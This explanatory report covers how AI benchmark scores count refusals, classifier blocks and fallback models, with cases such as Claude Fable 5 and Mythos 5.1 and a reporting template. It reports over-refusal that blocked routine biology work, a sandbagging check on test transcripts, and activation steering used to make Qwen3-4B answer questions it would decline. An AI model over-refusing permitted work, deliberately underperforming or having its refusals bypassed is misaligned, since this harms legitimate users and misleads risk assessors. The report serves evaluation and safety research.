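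The 85% reduction is based on a count of refusals, so interpreting it also requires labels for which requests were harmful. Harmless requests can account for the whole reduction only if they made up at least 85% of the earlier blocks. That is plausible for a filter that had blocked almost all biology, and Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. But the announcement gives no figure for harmful requests, so outsiders can't calculate J before and after the change.

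Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives at launch, even though it expected them to frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic.

Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the filter was too strict. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

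The update helped patients, students and doctors more than scientists. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Evaluations can avoid disputes over labels by leaving out the disputed requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether refusals withstand users' attempts to get around them. It omits bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context.

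The score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests, R, with the compliance rate on harmless requests, C, and gives more weight to refusals. As an ordinary weighted average, this is

score = wR + (1 − w)C, with w greater than 0.5.

With equal weights, the score would be (J + 1)/2. If w is two thirds instead, System G scores 88% and System F 63%, but a system that refuses everything gets 67% and one that answers everything gets 33%. The extra weight makes sense for severe harms, but it also partly rewards blanket refusal, so buyers should look at both rates as well as the score.

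Artificial Analysis treats blocks by a provider's API and refusals by the model as different ways of refusing. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, where both can occur. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, so any refusal there comes from the model.

The firm made this choice because the test should show what a motivated attacker could do. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the filter, so a score that included one would overstate the protection. A filter might not help much in biology anyway, as LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* argues from tests of such classifiers.

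On the other hand, a company that builds a customer service chatbot on an open-weight model can add a filter that its customers can't remove. For that company, the index compares closed products with an unfinished one. Adding the filter could make the open-weight model compare better or worse, because it would raise the refusal rate on harmful requests but would probably also block some harmless ones.

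The argument about attackers also applies to the model's own refusals. Itai and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it answer questions it would normally decline, and an attacker with the weights could do something similar. The index's set-up therefore represents a user who runs the model as downloaded, and it may still overstate how safe open-weight models are against a skilled attacker. A buyer would learn more from a second test with the filter they plan to use.

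### Who decides what a system should refuse

The labels come from a different source in each of these cases. RefusalBench relies on public databases and government lists, BioTIER on a consensus of experts, and the Safety Index on harms that industry partners identified as most serious. For Fable 5, Anthropic writes the rules itself. A request to make a pathogen more deadly would probably get the same label in every case. Requests are harder to label when a scientist has a good reason to ask for something that could also help an attacker.

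Suppose a vaccine developer asks how to measure the amount of live virus in a sample. Let p be the probability that someone who sends this request has harmful intentions, H the expected harm from answering such a person, and B the loss from refusing an honest one. Refusing is better on average if

p > B/(B + H).

If H is a million times B, a system should refuse even when only two in a million people who ask are malicious. A strict filter can therefore be reasonable even though nearly everyone it blocks is innocent. Most of the dispute is about the sizes of p, H and B.

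Anthropic argues that H is very large because its assessments found that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities not available anywhere else. It also argues that p is hard to estimate from the text, since sophisticated attackers present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The two can look very similar. For example, to develop the blood pressure drug captopril, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

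Biologists put more emphasis on B. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says that current refusals disrupt legitimate work, and quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration". Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal in an automated protein-design pipeline stops the whole process rather than just making the result worse. These disruptions would be easier to accept if the filters were precise, but LatchBio notes that the four providers in BioSecBench-Refusal tended to refuse routine tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard.

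Another objection is that H is smaller than developers suggest if an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, and concludes that even the best closed safeguards offer little practical security while permissive open models are freely available. In the study by Marshall and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that a system should refuse. But the judges checked only whether the model provided what the user wanted, not whether the answer was correct. The objection is therefore stronger for standard methods that many models explain well than for the expert-level help that worries Anthropic most.

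Checking who the user is can lower p without changing anyone's view of H or B. SecureBio recommends opening the dual-use tier to verified researchers, and Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Someone still has to decide who should qualify. A student or an independent researcher may have a legitimate need but no institution to vouch for it, and an attacker may work at a respected laboratory. Evaluators who test a verified account need a second set of labels for the dual-use tasks, because a refusal that is correct for the public may be a mistake for that user.

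## Choosing what to publish for each purpose

A buyer, a researcher and a risk assessor can all work from the same log of results, but they need different numbers from it.

| Question | Number to use | What to read beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Should we buy this product? | Score on all tasks, with the safeguards and fallback the buyer will have | Attempt rate in the buyer's field |
| How fast is AI improving? | Score on attempted tasks with bounds, or a score with lighter safeguards | Number of abstentions |
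| Could this model help someone do serious harm? | Score of the least restricted version | Evidence on how well the safeguards hold |

### What a buyer needs

A developer's best published score may be for a version most customers can't use. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a score of 77.6% on SpatialBench Verified, a set of 115 problems about gene activity in slices of tissue. That score is for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards. In LatchBio's tests on this benchmark, it refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in Pi.

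Suppose that Fable 5.1 does as well as Mythos 5.1 whenever it isn't blocked. Without a fallback, a buyer would then get about

0.832 × 77.6 ≈ 65% in Claude Code and 0.507 × 77.6 ≈ 39% in Pi.

If Claude Opus 5 is the fallback and matches its own score of 72.5% on the blocked tasks, the estimates rise to about 77% and 75%. These figures are rough because the blocked tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. But they suggest that the fallback setting matters more to this buyer than the choice of harness, and LatchBio recommends turning the fallback on.

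The attempt rate should cover the buyer's own kind of work, and "biology" can be too broad a category. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, but did refuse some analyses of the human genome, such as how gene variants influence a patient's response to a drug. A clinical genetics laboratory would therefore see more refusals than a mouse laboratory.

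Buyers can measure how often a system declines tasks by running a sample of their real tasks through the account they plan to use. If the system declines none of 60 typical tasks, the true rate is probably below 5%. With only 20 tasks, it could still be as high as 14%.

### What a researcher needs

The best score for tracking ability over time comes from a version with lighter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1, the version with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so the safeguards probably lowered the score. In the previous generation, Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 scored 42%, so the gain was 16 points for Mythos and 14 for Fable. That difference is well within the noise, but a bigger change in safeguards between generations could badly distort a trend.

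Most researchers can access only the public version of a model. They can publish the score on attempted tasks together with a worst-case bound that counts abstentions as failures. They also need to use the same rule for counting abstentions at every point on the trend line.

### What a risk assessor needs

Mistaking a refusal for inability is most dangerous when the test is meant to detect harmful skills. Anthropic treats a score on the Virology Capabilities Test as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. If a version with the same knowledge refused 62% of the questions, spread evenly, and each refusal scored zero, it would score just below the experts' average. The assessor might then conclude that the model knows less than a virologist, when it has the knowledge and only a filter or a habit of refusing keeps users from getting it.

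Anthropic therefore tests Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets, and the system card labels which one Anthropic used. Even Mythos 5.1 refused too often on several biological tests prone to "refusal-based underperformance", so Anthropic took those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual harmlessness safeguards.

The company tested Mythos 5.1's hacking ability with all safeguards off. It wrote a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The card gives no hacking scores for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired consistently across all these tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 would have done the tasks instead. A Fable 5.1 score would have made the new model look no better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

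Even with its safeguards removed, the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, which Anthropic judged too few to affect its conclusions. The company also had a grader model check 800 transcripts from the biological and hacking tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), and found no sign of any that would have affected the results. This was a light check, but risk assessors need something like it because a deliberately weak answer would look like a lack of skill.

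A score measured without safeguards indicates how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. The danger of the public product also depends on how hard the safeguards are to get around, and Anthropic says this is extremely difficult but not impossible. The fallback model needs testing too. When Anthropic repeated its test of misaligned behaviour on Fable 5.1 with the fallback on, several measures got slightly worse because the conversation was sometimes handed to a less well-aligned model.

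Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the next generation's two November products again share one model and differ only in their safeguards. The biological risk results he quotes from the system card are for Mythos 5.2.

### Several counting rules in one document

Labelling the version doesn't settle how to count blocked tasks. The September system card uses several rules:

| Test | Version | What happened to blocked work |
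|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Fable 5.1 | Scored zero |
| Toolathlon (using office and web tools) | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 worked on 11 of 324 trials; 4 more ended and counted as failures |
| ProgramBench with teams of agents | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 took over some turns in 72% of episodes, but under 1% of all turns |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Both | A fallback model took over from Fable 5.1; the card gives no count |

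The card's main summary table puts Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one column, so readers have to check each test's notes to find out which product and rule they are looking at.

The Toolathlon note is the most useful because readers can use it to calculate bounds on the score. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, or 252 passes, and blocks affected 15 trials. If Fable 5.1 had worked through all 15 itself, its score could have been anywhere from 74.4% to 82.4%. Opus 5 scored 80.6% with its classifiers off, which is within that range, so the results don't show which model is better at these tasks.

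The ProgramBench figures show why a report has to state the unit of any fallback share. Opus 5 was used in 72% of episodes but under 1% of turns. A reader who saw only the first figure might think Opus 5 did most of the work, while one who saw only the second might think it hardly mattered, even though one turn can decide a long task. Comparisons over time also need the same unit. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens in the firm's main index, whereas in June it had reported a fallback on 8% of tasks for Fable 5. These figures don't show that fallbacks halved, because one is a share of tokens and the other a share of tasks.

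### Evaluators' written policies

Evaluators have been slower to write general rules than to disclose what they did in particular cases. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and then reviews them by hand, according to the November 2026 version of its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm says this "may lower scores" if every available service for a closed model blocks a question, but it calls the effect "not material".

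That is probably true while the fallback is on. Without it, the effect would have been material, since Opus 4.8 contributed about 4 points to Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam. The rule on retries may also miss Claude models' refusals, because those refusals aren't returned as failed requests.

The policy handles abstentions better. In AA-Briefcase, the firm's test of long office projects, an agent that finds a task impossible can call a special command and give its reason. The instructions forbid using it "to escape difficulty". An evaluator can count these cases without interpreting the agent's final message, although an agent may misuse the command.

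Vals AI had said it was developing a policy on refusals, but in mid-November 2026 its *Methodology* still contained no rule on refusals or fallback models. The *Methodology* does explain the firm's error bars, which don't cover differences in "deployment settings". Vals AI reports an error of ±1.94 points for Fable 5's score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. Changing the counting rule moved that score by 37.62 points, about 19 times the reported error.

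### The case for a single headline number

People who publish rankings can reasonably object that a leaderboard with 150 systems has to sort them by something. If it shows two scores that rank the systems differently, developers will advertise whichever score ranks their own system higher, and many readers will give up or use the column they saw first.

A leaderboard can sort by one number and print another beside it. Many already print an error bar, and an attempt rate takes no more room. A single run can also give scores both with and without a fallback model. Suppose System A gets 146 of 200 tasks right with its fallback on, and the log shows that the fallback model solved 26 of them. System A solved the other 120 alone, so its score is 73% with the fallback and 60% without it.

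A leaderboard should sort by the score most useful to its main readers. For buyers, that is the score of the product as sold, and the entry should name any second model the product uses. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) did this in a few words, listing its leader as Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback".

Adding a second score often doesn't change the ranking. When the first score counts blocked tasks as failures, a system can overtake the one above it on the second score only if its share of blocked tasks is larger than the gap between their first scores. For example, a system that trails by five points and had 1% of its tasks blocked would still trail if it had solved every blocked task. A publisher who wants a simple table could show the second score only where it might change a rank.

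### What each rule rewards

Published scores also influence what developers build. If refusals count as failures, a developer can raise a score by loosening the filter without improving the model. Fable 5 might have climbed from 94th place to near the top of GPQA Diamond that way. Anthropic did loosen its biology filter in August, but user frustration explains the change at least as well as leaderboards do, so it isn't good evidence that leaderboards lead developers to loosen filters.

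Some of this pressure is useful, because a developer can also raise the score by making the filter more precise. Benchmark authors can encourage this by leaving out any task that a careful system should refuse. Every safety refusal on the remaining tasks is then an over-refusal, so penalising it is fair. But loosening a filter is easier than improving it, so a separate safety test should check that the system still refuses harmful requests.

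Dropping declined tasks from the score rewards systems for declining hard tasks. A system that scores 80% on attempted tasks raises that score, on average, whenever it declines a task it has less than an 80% chance of solving. A filter that happens to block a hard subject has the same effect, even if the developer didn't intend it. Publishing the attempt rate makes the problem visible, and leaderboards could also exclude systems that attempt too few tasks.

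Blending in a fallback model's answers hides the cost of a bad filter. If a filter blocks a share d of the tasks, and the main model would have solved a share s of those while the fallback solves a share f, the blended score falls by only

d × (s − f).

When the fallback is nearly as good as the main model, blocking harmless requests barely lowers the developer's score and can even raise it. In the 200-task example, the fallback solved 65% of the blocked biology tasks, while System A solved 60% of the biology tasks it attempted. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.8 alone scored 79.9%, about two points more than Fable 5.1.

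However, blending puts developers under less pressure to remove a strict filter that the public needs, because the filter lowers their score less. This is a good reason to allow a blended score beside the others, but it doesn't justify crediting the main model with another model's answers.

Rerunning blocked tasks until they go through removes the penalty for an inconsistent filter, and with it the developer's incentive to fix the filter. Publishing the first-try score keeps some of that incentive.

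### A reporting template

The table below shows a completed report for System A. The counts come from the 200-task example, and the other details are invented. In this version, the evaluator turned on a fallback called Model Z.

| Item | Entry for System A |
|---|---|
| System | Public version, ordinary account, high effort |
| Date of the run | 12–13 November 2026 |
| Harness | Inspect 0.3.287, one trial per task |
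| Refusal settings | Safeguards on, no retries, blocked tasks go to Model Z |
| Tasks set | 200 (60 biology, 140 other) |
| Correct | 120 |
| Wrong | 30 |
| Abstentions | 10 |
| Classifier blocks | 40, all biology |
| Model refusals | 0 |
| Impossible tasks, partial compliance, technical failures | 0 |
| Attempt rate | 75% (biology 33%, other subjects 93%) |
| Score on all tasks | 60%, standard error 3.5 points |
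| Score on attempted tasks | 80% (120 of 150) |
| Score with only the blocks left out | 75% (120 of 160) |
| Bounds | 60% to 80% |
| Fallback share | Model Z took over 40 tasks (20%) and solved 26 |
| Score with fallback | 73% (146 of 200) |
| Who labelled the causes | Blocks: the service's refusal signal. Abstentions: two people who worked separately and agreed on all ten |

The upper bound and the score on attempted tasks are both 80% only by coincidence.

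A report on many systems won't have room for the full table in its main text, so the table can go in an appendix. The main text can summarize each system in one line: "System A, 12–13 November 2026: 60% on all tasks, 75% attempted, 80% on attempted tasks, 73% with Model Z as fallback."

The row on labelling shows whether the cause labels come from the service's own signal or from a judge model, which is less reliable. Readers should also know if the developer assigned the labels itself, because a developer may prefer "safety refusal" to "lack of competence".

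### Why the date matters

A filter can change while the product keeps its name and version number. Suppose System A's developer retuned its filter in December, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's in August, and also cut the blocks by about 85%, from 40 tasks to six. If System A solved 60% of the 34 newly unblocked tasks, it would gain about 20 correct answers, and its score on all tasks would rise from 60% to about 70%. Someone comparing two undated reports would probably think the model had become more capable.

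The report should give the first and last day of the run, because an update can happen during a long run. Evaluators can also keep a small fixed set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and send it at the start and end of each run. If the number of blocked requests changes, the filter has probably changed, even if the developer announced nothing.

### Signs that a score hides declined tasks

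Many published scores come with none of this information. Readers should be suspicious in these cases:

- The score drops suddenly in one subject, especially biology or security, while the others hold steady.
- The log counts empty answers as successful responses. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, shows an example of a Fable 5 refusal in which the field for the answer is an empty list.
- The number of tasks behind the score varies between systems. LatchBio could not easily compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 in numbers, partly because Fable 5.1 had answered so few tasks.
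- A leading model scores exactly zero, or runs a difficult benchmark at almost no cost.
- The score carries one model's name, but the notes mention a fallback without saying how often it answered.

None of these signs proves that a system declined tasks, because a subject can be difficult and a crash can leave an empty answer. The evaluator can settle most of these doubts by publishing the number of declined tasks for each system and subject.
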